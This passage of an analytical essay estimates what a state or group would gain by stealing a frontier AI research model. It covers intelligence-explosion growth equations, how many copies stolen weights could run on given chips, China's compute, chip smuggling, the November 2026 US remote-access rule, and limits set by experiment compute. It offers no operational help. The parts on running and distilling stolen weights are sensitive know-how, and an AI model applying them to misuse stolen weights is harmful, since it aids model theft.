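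Toner and colleagues doubted that new evidence would settle the matter, because each side can explain away results that seem to contradict it. At the time, models had trouble using a mouse and keyboard. A sceptic could take this as a sign of limited intelligence, while an optimist could blame poor software tools and expect a sudden improvement once the tools improved. When AI automates more tasks, an optimist sees progress speeding up, while a sceptic sees AI finishing the easy tasks before getting stuck on the hard ones.

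The 2026 results are open to the same dispute. Optimists can cite Anthropic's doubled pace, and sceptics can cite the agents that completed all the engineering but failed to answer the research questions.

The workshop suggested tracking progress through research tasks in rough order of difficulty: engineering, running experiments, coming up with ideas, and setting the direction of research programmes. At the time, the organisers knew of no benchmarks for the last two. The tests by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues have begun to cover them, and models do much better on engineering than on ideas and direction. Clear success on the harder tasks would be stronger evidence that a stolen model could work without expert supervision than any further rise in the share of code written by models.

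Toner and colleagues also recommended tracking how much computing power companies give to experiments designed by AI, how often people step in, and how long companies keep their best models internal. This information gives a more realistic picture than a benchmark, but companies may not want to share it, as Anthropic's redactions show.

### What the thief would gain

A thief gains only the difference between the stolen model and the best one it could otherwise use. For example, its current model might make its algorithms improve 1.3 times as fast as they would without AI, and the stolen model might make them improve 1.5 times as fast. The theft would then speed up its progress by about 15 percent (1.5 / 1.3 ≈ 1.15), rather than 50 percent.

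Even a thief with no good models of its own could download open-weight ones. Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). In October, Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026). Neither figure measures research ability, and the difference between them shows how much the gap can vary by skill. Unreleased models would be further ahead than either figure suggests.

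Suppose that a developer's multiplier rose steadily from 1.3 to 2 over the past year, and that the thief would get the same multiplier from each model as the developer did. The table shows how much the thief would gain, for gaps like these, by stealing the newest model. The last column gives the total extra progress, in months of research without AI, by the time the thief would have had an equally good model without the theft.

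| Age of the thief's best alternative | Multiplier it already gives | Immediate gain in pace | Total extra progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.83 | 10% | about 8 days |
| 6 months | 1.65 | 21% | about 1 month |
| 9 months | 1.48 | 36% | about 2.4 months |

The totals are small because the thief's alternatives keep improving. A stolen research model speeds up the thief's research only while it is better than what the thief could build or download.

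The gain from theft would be larger if multipliers were rising faster. If the developer's multiplier rose from 2 to 5 in a year, a thief whose best alternative was six months old would already have a multiplier of 3.5, and stealing the newest model would speed up the thief's research by 43 percent instead of 21. A model that could do all the research by itself might be worth far more, but no model has yet done so in a public test.

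## Whether AI research done by AI feeds on itself

A stolen model that could do all of its new owner's research would be worth far more if each improvement made the next one come sooner. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or better ones, which speeds up research. But researchers find the easiest improvements first, so later ones take more work. If the speedup outweighs the added difficulty, the result is a software intelligence explosion. Otherwise, automation gives research a boost that gradually wears off.

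### The growth equation

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate both outcomes with AI researchers that write papers. One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and the first two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, progress slows down. The second doubling takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months, and the third takes 18, which four researchers write in four and a half months.

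If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months. The times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. That is impossible, so the example must stop describing reality at some point, but progress could become very fast before then.

A standard economic model of innovation, adapted to AI, expresses the same contest as an equation:

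g = k(CA)^λ A^(−β)

Here A is software efficiency, and g is its growth rate. C is computing power, so CA is the amount of AI research labour, because doubling either the number of chips or the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that can run. The constant k sets the overall pace. λ (lambda) reflects how much researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's efforts. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers only double the pace. β (beta) reflects how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. If β is 1, then once software is twice as efficient, the same number of researchers improve it at half the rate.

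Collecting the powers of A gives g = kC^λ A^(λ−β). With a fixed number of chips, growth therefore speeds up as software improves if λ is larger than β, and slows down if λ is smaller.

Historical data can address this through r, the returns to software research. When people do the research, their effort takes the place of CA. If effort grows steadily, it pushes the growth rate of software up at λ times the growth rate of effort, while the growing difficulty of ideas pulls it down at β times the growth rate of software. Software progress is steady when these effects cancel out, with software growing λ/β times as fast as effort. Each doubling of effort then brings λ/β doublings of software, so r = λ/β.

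Once AI does the research, each doubling of software also doubles the research effort. The next doubling comes sooner if r is above 1, because the extra effort more than makes up for ideas getting harder to find, and takes longer if r is below 1. The first example with the papers has an r of about 0.6, and the second has an r of about 1.7.

Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this kind of model describes a growing number of AI researchers rather than more intelligent ones. Such a model may therefore underestimate what is possible, because AI could also work on making itself smarter.

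### Estimating r from past research

Eth and Davidson looked at how much software improved as the number of human researchers grew. They relied mainly on Epoch AI's work on computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers in the field and obtained a median r of 1.4, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4.

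Its central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best use of limited resources), 1.6 for the amount of data that AI needs to learn by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson added a rough estimate of 4 for algorithms in general. The typical algorithm they considered had improved by 28 percent a year, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates had grown by about 7 percent a year.

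These figures leave out both new capabilities and the improvements made after a model's main training. Eth and Davidson thought that accounting for each might double r, which gave them a best guess of 1 to 4. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of computing power for experiments, and AI systems doing research with a fixed number of chips would not.

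The evidence has obvious weaknesses. A count of researchers ignores changes in their ability. The vision data measure the compute needed to train a model, whereas the number of AI researchers depends on the compute needed to run one. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) also gives estimates above and below 1 for computer vision, trial-and-error learning and language models, and calls the measures of research input and output very imperfect. The data show that a software intelligence explosion is possible, but they are too weak to show that it is likely.

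Progress could be fast even with r below 1. Eth and Davidson give an example in which r is 0.7 and software efficiency doubles in the first month after full automation. Each later doubling takes longer, but software still becomes about 30 times as efficient in a little under a year. A thief could gain a lot from such a burst even without an explosion.

### How far it might go

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulated what would happen after AI research was fully automated if computing power stayed constant and nobody paused to check for safety. They began with an AI company that replaced each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Although this gives the company 900 times as much research labour, Davidson and Houlden expected software progress to become only about eight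 times as fast, because parallel researchers duplicate work and experiments still need chips.

They ran the simulation many times with values drawn from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Possible gain in software efficiency before the ceiling, in factors of ten | 6 | 11 | 16 |
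| Doublings of research speed from doubling AI labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Their median r also starts from the 1.4 for computer vision. They double it because efficient training makes models more capable, and raise it to about 4 for improvements after the main training. They then lower it to 3 because the supply of computing power for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers could no longer look for algorithms that work only on larger hardware. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 to account for the easy improvements that people will have found by 2030. These adjustments nearly triple the measured value and then cut it by 70 percent, so the final figure depends more on judgment than on data.

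The ceiling is even more speculative. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes about 10^28 calculations, and that a human brain performs about 10^24 in 30 years of learning. AI training could therefore become 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning, though they allow for anything from 100 to a million times. They guess that ideal software could be 10,000 to 10 billion times as efficient as the brain, because the brain sees little data for its size, spends much of its time on irrelevant things and is constrained by biology. Gains on this scale would far exceed any on record. In the simulation, r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the ceiling.

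Davidson and Houlden estimated a roughly 60 percent chance that at least three years of AI progress would happen within one year, and a roughly 20 percent chance that at least ten would. They measure these years at the recent overall pace of progress, and attribute half of that progress to software and half to computing power. Producing three years of overall progress through software alone therefore requires six years' worth of software progress. Allowing for the time needed to train each new model hardly changed the results.

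The feedback loop contributes less to the 60 percent figure than one might expect from the name "intelligence explosion". Even without acceleration, an eightfold speed-up that lasted a year would produce eight years of software progress, or four years of overall progress. At the median r of 1.2, each doubling of software takes only about 3 percent less time than the one before, and the acceleration ends about a sixth of the way to the ceiling. Ten years of progress in one year would require a much stronger loop or a larger initial speed-up.

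*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates about a 50 percent chance that the software loop alone would accelerate. The estimate rises to 75 percent if AI also designed better chips, and to 90 percent if robots also built the chip factories. Those loops would take longer, because new factories take years to build, and they would favor countries with a strong industrial base, such as China.

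### What changed in 2026

Estimates of r depend on how fast software normally improves. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that efficiency grows about sixfold a year, or doubles about every four and a half months. Epoch AI's essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50. The range is wide because companies rarely publish how much computing power they use for training, and because benchmarks become too easy before they can show a long trend.

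*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an older estimate that software improved threefold a year. It assumes that research effort, which in its model includes computing power as well as people, also tripled each year. Software therefore doubles once for each doubling of effort, a return of about 1.

They then asked whether today's partly automated research already sustains its own acceleration. They calculated that it would if each extra point on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities made research at least 15 percent more productive. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, and its staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity from AI. Even that gain, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely an overestimate, works out at only 9 percent a point. They concluded that the feedback loop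 was not yet self-sustaining but was getting stronger. The doubled pace that METR measured at Anthropic is compatible with this, because a feedback loop can speed up research without being strong enough to sustain the acceleration.

Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion depends on how fast software improves. If software improves sixfold a year while effort still triples, the threshold falls from 15 percent to between 9 and 10 percent. At tenfold a year it falls to about 7 percent, below the generous estimate of what AI already contributes. But research effort has probably also grown faster than they assumed, which would mean a lower return to effort and a higher threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on running coding models had risen 100-fold in six months.

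Another criticism is that some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Epoch AI's essay describes an experiment in which an older type of neural network needed 6.3 times as much computing power as a newer type at a small scale, and 26 times as much at a scale 30 times larger. Much of the measured progress in software may therefore come from using a few good algorithms in ever larger training runs, and training runs could not keep growing with a fixed number of chips. If software progress would be half as fast without larger training runs, r would also be half as large. Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2 already includes a reduction for this, so halving it would count part of the problem twice, but even a modest further cut would take it below 1.

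Ord's main criticism is that AI improves itself in cycles, and each cycle takes time, for example to train a new model. Progress can approach infinity only if the length of the cycles shrinks towards zero, which Ord considers highly unlikely. Ord finds it more plausible that progress would accelerate while the cycles got shorter, settle at a fast but steady rate of growth, and then level off near a ceiling. Eth and Davidson had argued that developers could use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten training. With a 30-fold gain, for instance, they could do a training run that is effectively ten times larger in a third of the time. This would delay the limit Ord describes but not remove it.

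### Whether training data would run out

AI models learn from enormous amounts of text, code and practice problems, and past progress relied on getting more and better data. Some researchers think that most of the progress credited to better algorithms came from better data. If so, AI systems doing research inside a data centre might soon run out of material to learn from.

Forethought answers this objection in a later article. The quantity of data is unlikely to be the problem, because software progress includes learning the same things from less data, and researchers can use the same data in many experiments. Quality is a more serious difficulty. Developers now pay experts to demonstrate their work, and they turn existing software into practice problems for AI. Once AI is better than the experts, it has to create material better than any that exists, which takes more time and computing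 power.

New research methods cause a similar problem. Today's models understand current methods partly because people have written millions of articles and programs that use them. A method that AI had just invented would have no such articles or programs, so the next model might understand it poorly unless AI wrote many varied examples.

Forethought accepts that both problems would slow progress, but argues that progress would still accelerate because they would lengthen every step by about the same proportion. Suppose one step would have taken four months and the next step one month. If both take 50 percent longer, they take six months and 1.5 months, and the second is still faster. Forethought would be surprised if the whole explosion took more than twice as long.

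This reply works only if the handicap stays roughly constant. In Forethought's example, the second step is so much faster that progress would keep accelerating even if the handicap grew a good deal. But at Davidson and Houlden's median r, each doubling is only 3 percent quicker than the last, so a handicap that grew by 4 percent with each doubling would make progress slow down. Data is therefore unlikely to stop a strong feedback loop but could stop a weak one.

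### Three cases after a theft

Suppose a thief copies a fully automated research model and gets the same software efficiency as the developer, including the methods needed to build on it. The theft makes A equal for both sides but does not change C, so the ratio of their growth rates at the moment of the theft is the ratio of their computing power raised to the power λ. If λ is 0.5 and the thief has a tenth of the developer's computing power, the thief's initial growth rate is 0.1^0.5, or about 32 percent, of the developer's.

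The penalty depends on how much effort researchers waste by working in parallel. If λ were 1, output would be proportional to the number of researchers, and the thief, with a tenth as many as the developer, would start at 10 percent of the developer's rate. If λ were 0.3, the thief would start at 50 percent. The equation does not include any separate limit set by experiments.

While both sides' computing power stays fixed, the thief follows the developer's path at 32 percent of the speed, so it takes about 3.2 years to reach the level the developer reaches in one. The resulting gap in software efficiency depends on the shape of the path. The table shows how many times as efficient the developer's software is as the thief's, assuming that the developer's software initially grows fast enough to double in three months and that λ stays at 0.5.

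| Case | After 1 year | After 2 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1.25, no ceiling | 10 | about 470 | Grows without limit |
| r = 0.5, no ceiling | 2.8 | 4 | Settles at 10 |
| r = 1.25, ceiling at 1,000 times the starting level | 10 | about 145 | Falls to 1 |

With r above 1, the developer's lead over the thief grows. The developer's software improves faster from the start, and the better software speeds up its research further. The thief's progress accelerates too, but it reaches each stage later, when the developer is already moving much faster. The theft still has lasting value for the thief, because its progress would have accelerated later if it had started from worse software.

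With r below 1, software progress slows for both sides, and the ratio of their software efficiency settles at a value that depends on their computing power. The thief ends up with the developer's efficiency multiplied by (thief's C / developer's C)^(r/(1−r)). At an r of 0.5 the exponent is 1, so a thief with a tenth of the computing power ends up with software a tenth as efficient. At an r of 0.7, the same thief's software ends up more than 200 times less efficient. The formula doesn't include the starting level of software, so a thief that could have automated its research without the theft would eventually reach the same ratio. The theft gets it to each level of efficiency sooner, but this advantage fades over time.

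If both face the same ceiling, the thief eventually catches up, because the developer runs out of improvements to find. In the table's example, the developer reaches the ceiling after about 22 months and the thief after about five years and eight months. The example's ceiling is much lower than Davidson and Houlden's lowest estimate, which is a millionfold gain. A higher ceiling would keep the developer ahead for longer, and what it did in that time might matter more than the eventual tie.

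All three cases assume that an algorithm works equally well for both sides. If the best algorithms show their full benefit only in very large training runs, a thief with a tenth of the computing power would gain less from the same software, and its growth rate would start below 32 percent of the developer's. The thief would do better if it acquired more chips, and with more computing power than the developer, it would pull away when r is above 1.

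## How many copies a thief could run

A thief can duplicate a stolen research model's weights for almost nothing, but each running copy needs computing power, so the thief's chips limit how much work the model can do. On one set of assumptions, a thief with 760 advanced chips could run a few thousand copies, and one that controlled all of China's AI chips could run more than 20 million. If the model has to think for a very long time about each problem, both numbers could be a hundred times smaller.

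### The formula

A simple formula gives a rough idea of how far a thief's inference compute would stretch:

copies = usable operations per second ÷ (2 × active parameters × tokens per second per copy)

An operation is one multiplication or addition. Chipmakers advertise the most operations a chip can do in a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The usable operations per second are the advertised speed times the number of chips times the utilisation, the share of the advertised speed that the chips reach in practice.

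The rest of the formula gives how many operations each copy needs per second. Many large models use only some of their weights, or parameters, at a time, and those in use are called the active parameters. Models read and write text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. For each token, the model multiplies every active parameter by another number and adds the result to a running total, so the 2 in the formula counts two operations per active parameter.

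Suppose a thief has 100,000 chips that each do 10^15 operations per second, about the speed of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chip when it works with 16-bit numbers. At 10 percent utilisation, the chips provide 10^19 operations per second. If the model has 200 billion active parameters and each copy writes 50 tokens per second, a copy needs 2 × (2 × 10^11) × 50 = 2 × 10^13 operations per second. The thief can therefore run about 500,000 copies, or five per chip. Each would write about 37 words per second, roughly 15 times as fast as people talk.

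### Why memory often runs out first

The formula covers only arithmetic, but a chip also has to fetch the weights from its memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and can read about 3.35 terabytes per second. If each parameter takes up one byte, 200 billion active parameters take up 200 gigabytes. Reading them at that speed takes about 60 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes 0.4 milliseconds. Hardware running a single copy would therefore spend more than 99 percent of its time waiting for weights.

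Operators get around this by running many copies together. The chips fetch the weights once and use them to write the next token for every copy in the group. But each copy also needs working memory for the text it has read and written, and a copy that has spent days on a research project may need a lot.

Suppose the full set of weights takes up three terabytes and the thief splits it across each group of 100 H100s. The weights then fill 30 of each chip's 80 gigabytes. If a copy needs 25 gigabytes of working memory, only two copies fit on each chip, so the 100,000 chips run 200,000 copies instead of 500,000. Each chip also must read nearly everything in its memory for every round of tokens, which limits each copy to about 42 tokens per second.

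Slow connections between chips can reduce speed further. When a model is split across several chips, they have to exchange intermediate results many times for each token, and they sit idle while they wait.

Analysts usually compare stocks of chips in H100-equivalents. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, this measure divides a chip's peak speed with 8-bit numbers by that of an H100. The article cautions against relying on speed alone. Two countries with the same number of H100-equivalents might be able to run quite different numbers of copies.

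### When each task needs more thinking

Developers can often get better answers from a model by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. If this takes 100 times more inference per task, the 500,000 copies can complete only as many tasks as 5,000 could before.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that stolen weights become somewhat less valuable as models use more computing power for each task. A thief avoids the cost of training but still has to pay to run the model. If the computing power used for each task rose 100-fold while the amount used to train the best models stopped growing, running costs would be most of the total at a large scale, so the theft would save relatively little.

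An earlier version of the argument, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), adds that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year, which reduces what the thief saves. It also suggests a rule of thumb that a tenfold increase in inference helps about as much as a fivefold increase in training, so a hundredfold increase in inference would help about as much as a 25-fold increase in training. A thief that could not afford the extra inference would get much worse results than the developer from the same weights.

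Ord makes an exception for thieves who need only a few tasks done, such as those looking for information about chemical or biological weapons. They can use a lot of computation on each task without needing many chips. Inference scaling may increase this danger, because it lets more models become capable enough for these tasks.

AI research is mostly large-scale work, because it involves huge numbers of small jobs. If 1,000 researchers each used $7,000 of AI output a day at customer prices, as OpenAI's heaviest users do, they would use about $1.75 billion in 250 working days.

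Some research tasks matter far more than others. A better training method, for example, can improve every later model. A thief could let the stolen model think 1,000 times longer about the most important questions and do the routine work using little computing power. Even a thief with few chips might get some good ideas this way, but would struggle to test them, because experiments need chips too.

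Ord's argument also measures the value of the weights by the money the thief saves. This makes sense for a model that the thief could have trained or rented. But if the developer alone has the model, theft gives the thief something they could not otherwise get, even if the model is expensive to run.

Longer thinking also reduces the developer's effective number of copies by the same factor. This makes the model less useful to both sides but does not by itself change the ratio of the thief's copies to the developer's. In the growth equation, if λ is 0.5, a hundredfold drop in copies makes fully automated research ten times slower for each side.

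### China's computing power

Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies' known purchases gave them just over 5 percent of the world total at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips or capacity rented abroad. That is about a million H100-equivalents, compared with about five million owned by Google.

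Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total and roughly as many as the American developer xAI had at the time. It combines two methods, one based on indictments and press investigations of chips that left legitimate supply chains, and the other on the number of sellers in China's grey market and how much they sell. The 90 percent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

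In September 2026, Kondi's *Covert Compute* (2026) described restricted Nvidia chips still being smuggled into China, including through Southeast Asia and purchases by universities. In December, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of chips had reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That is roughly a million H100s, if each H100 and its share of the server use about 1.4 kilowatts.

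China's own chips cannot yet fill the gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The main obstacle is a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of this memory available as Huawei this year, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. IFP estimates that without American exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI computing power produced in 2026 as China.

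Huawei's existing chips may run more copies than their rated computing power suggests. Epoch AI's figures imply that they have nearly three times as much memory per unit of computing power as Nvidia's chips, and memory often limits how many copies a chip can run. But Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, so moving a stolen model onto them would take extra work.

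Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to nine million H100-equivalents for the number they rent and concludes that the true figure is unknown.

IFP estimated in October 2026 that China had access to a total of 4.6 million H100-equivalents, including one million rented abroad, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post. IFP expected the total to reach 8.8 million in 2027, with 2.8 million rented. It put the American advantage in computing power for training at about 16 to 1.

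### The rule on remote access

Just after IFP made its forecast for rented chips, the United States restricted such rentals through a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) treats concern about AI that improves itself as central to the debate over American technology controls.

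According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already provide such services have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the chips might end up elsewhere.

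The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure of chip speed. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) equates 790 million units with roughly 50,000 H100s, so 12 million comes to about 760 H100s. The rule counts data centres that work together over a network as one, which makes it harder to avoid the threshold by splitting up a large order.

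The rule has already disrupted the rental business. AIAIAI.FYI reported that SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled AI cloud business. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that Nvidia had also begun requiring its overseas cloud partners to keep 51 percent of their business non-Chinese. If China lost all of the one million H100-equivalents in IFP's estimate, its total would fall by about 22 percent. With λ at 0.5, fully automated research would then go about 12 percent slower.

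A thief might not want to run a stolen model on rented foreign chips, because the owner of the data centre or the American government could discover the model. It could instead run the model on chips in its own country and use the foreign chips to serve its ordinary customers. If it then lost the foreign chips, it would have to choose between serving those customers and doing its research.

Licensed imports could offset some of the loss. The first licensed H200s, Nvidia chips newer than the H100, have reached ByteDance and Tencent. But Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reports that most must stay in Hong Kong, which does not have the electricity to run them.

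### From chips to copies

The table estimates how many copies thieves with different numbers of chips could run, assuming five copies per chip as in the earlier example. It includes a large American data centre for comparison. Using 8-bit numbers could double these estimates, while a shortage of memory could more than halve them.

| Computing power | H100-equivalents | Copies | Copies if each task needs 100 times more inference |
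|---|---|---|---|
| The threshold in the November rule | 760 | 3,800 | 38 |
| A criminal group (assumed) | 1,000 | 5,000 | 50 |
| A smaller state (assumed) | 10,000 | 50,000 | 500 |
| Huawei's data centre at Horinger | 81,000 | 405,000 | 4,050 |
| A tenth of China's total | 460,000 | 2.3 million | 23,000 |
| Colossus 2, an American data centre | 1.2 million | 6 million | 60,000 |
| China's total | 4.6 million | 23 million | 230,000 |

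The Horinger figure comes from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. The site, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world. It could still run about 400,000 copies, so a Chinese thief would not need to build anything new to use a stolen model.

A large Chinese laboratory would still be well behind a leading American one. Suppose it had a tenth of China's total, or 460,000 H100-equivalents, and the American developer had only Colossus 2. The Chinese laboratory would have 38 percent as many copies and, with λ at 0.5, would do fully automated research at about 62 percent of the developer's pace. The developer probably has other data centres, which would widen the gap. China as a whole has almost four times the capacity of Colossus 2, but it could use that advantage only by taking chips from many companies.

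Russia would be in a much weaker position. Countries other than the United States and China together have 18 percent of the world's AI computing power, and Russia has only part of that. It is also under an American arms embargo, so it faces the same restrictions on renting chips as China. If Russia could gather 10,000 H100-equivalents, it could run 50,000 copies, which would still be a large workforce. If each task needed 100 times more inference, that would fall to the equivalent of 500 copies.

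A criminal group would be weaker still. Renting 1,000 H100s for a year costs about $26 million, assuming a price of $3 per chip per hour. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a January 2025 essay, argues that terrorist groups would struggle to get much output from a model that is expensive to run. OpenAI's o3 model then cost about $3,000 per task at its highest setting, so $3 million would have paid for 1,000 tasks. That might be enough to plan an attack but would not sustain a research programme.

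### What could loosen the limit

A thief could run more copies by using chips that now serve its customers. If a company used 20 percent of its chips for research and the rest for customers, moving half of the customer chips to the stolen model would triple the number of copies doing research. Chinese companies would give up less revenue by doing this than their American rivals would. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

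The developer could respond by moving its own chips from customers to research. It could also rent more, because Epoch AI notes that the leading American laboratories do not use most of the world's AI computing power. Taking chips from the thief's customers would therefore help the thief most if the developer did not know about the theft or did not want to disappoint its own customers.

The thief could also distil the stolen model into a smaller one. By the formula, if the smaller model had 20 billion active parameters instead of 200 billion, the thief could run ten times as many copies at the same speed. The thief could use the original to generate as much training data for the smaller model as its chips allowed, without a developer watching for suspicious use. It might then use the smaller, less able model for routine work and keep the original for difficult problems.

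Distillation can also reduce the need for long thinking. In a comment on the January 2025 essay, Gwern argued that much of the point of an expensive reasoning model is to produce training data for the next model. The developer keeps the successful solutions, removes the dead ends and trains a new model to reach the answers more directly. Gwern suggested that a model that costs 1,000 times the usual amount to run might lead to a better one that costs 100 times the usual amount, then one that costs ten times, and eventually one that costs no more than usual.

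AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, worked on this principle. As Ord's earlier essay explains, it began with a network that evaluated moves without looking ahead. The program then played 25,000 games against itself, using a search that ran the network thousands of times to explore possible moves. Training taught the network to predict the moves the slow search would choose, and the improved network then guided the next round of searches.

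A game of Go has a clear winner, which made it easy to tell whether the program was improving. Other commenters on the January 2025 essay doubted that the method would work as well where answers are hard to check. AI research has both kinds of task. It is easy to measure whether a program runs faster, but it may take months to find out whether a research direction was worth pursuing. The thief would also need computing power to train each new model.

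The stolen model might also find ways to run more efficiently. In the memory example, halving each copy's working memory would let four copies fit on each chip instead of two. The January 2025 essay estimated that the cost of inference was falling about tenfold a year. At that rate, a thief that could run 5,000 copies of a long-thinking model could run 50,000 on the same chips a year later.

The developer would probably find most of these savings first, so they would not help the thief catch up. The savings might still be very valuable to a smaller state, because going from 500 long-thinking copies to 5,000 could give it far more AI researchers than it could hire.

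## Whether scarce computing power for experiments limits the gain

Stealing a research model gives the thief AI researchers, but they have to test most of their ideas by training models, which takes chips. If ideas are already waiting to be tested, adding researchers mainly adds to the backlog. Under one plausible set of numbers, a thief with a tenth of the developer's experiment compute would speed up its research only 1.7 times, even with unlimited AI researchers. Under another, the speedup has no upper limit. The main attempt to determine which is right produced two opposite answers.

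Suppose a laboratory can run 100 experiments a week and one idea in ten works, so it makes ten improvements a week. If a research model comes up with 10,000 ideas a week, the laboratory can still test only 100 of them, but the model can help by picking the ones most likely to work. With perfect judgement, all 100 experiments would succeed and progress would be ten times as fast. To go any faster, the laboratory would need more chips or experiments that use less computing power.

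### A ceiling on the speed-up

Economists describe such limits with a production function, a formula that gives the output from any combination of inputs. A standard one is:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is experiment compute, and L is research labour, whether people or AI supply it. α (alpha) sets the weight of each input, and ρ (rho) sets how easily one can replace the other. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ). If σ (sigma) is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of computing power, but if it is below 1, a shortage of either input caps output.

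In this example, the developer's computing power for experiments (K), research labour (L) and rate of software progress (Y) all equal 1 before it automates its research. α is 0.5 and ρ is −0.5, so σ is about 0.67. If K stays at 1 while L grows without limit, L^(−0.5) approaches zero and Y approaches 0.5^(−2), which is 4. The developer's software therefore improves at most four times as fast as before, however many AI researchers it runs.

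Before the theft, a thief with the same number of human researchers and a tenth of the experiment compute works at [0.5 × 0.1^(−0.5) + 0.5]^(−2), or 0.23, of the developer's original pace. Unlimited labour raises that to at most 0.40, a gain of about 1.7 times. The thief gains less than the developer because a lack of experiment compute was already slowing it more.

The theft would still help the thief. If the developer automated its research and the thief could not, the thief's pace would fall from 23 percent of the developer's to about 6 percent. With the stolen model, it would fall only to 10 percent. The thief's relative pace falls either way because its one strength was a staff as large as the developer's, and automation makes research labour plentiful for both.

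The first tenfold increase in labour takes the thief from 0.23 to 0.33, which is more than half of its possible gain. A thief in this position would have little use for millions of copies of the model.

If ρ is 0 instead, the formula becomes Y = K^0.5 × L^0.5, and the same proportional rise in labour speeds up the developer and the thief by the same factor. A hundredfold rise makes each ten times as fast, so the developer goes from 1 to 10 and the thief from 0.32 to 3.2, and adding more labour would keep raising both paces without limit. The table gives results for several values of ρ, with every pace measured relative to the developer's original pace.

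| ρ | σ | Developer's highest pace | Thief's pace before theft | Thief's highest pace | Thief's largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 1.1 times |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 1.7 times |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5.7 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 2.3 times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 0.28 | 3.2 | 12 times |
| 0 | 1 | No limit | 0.32 | No limit | No limit |

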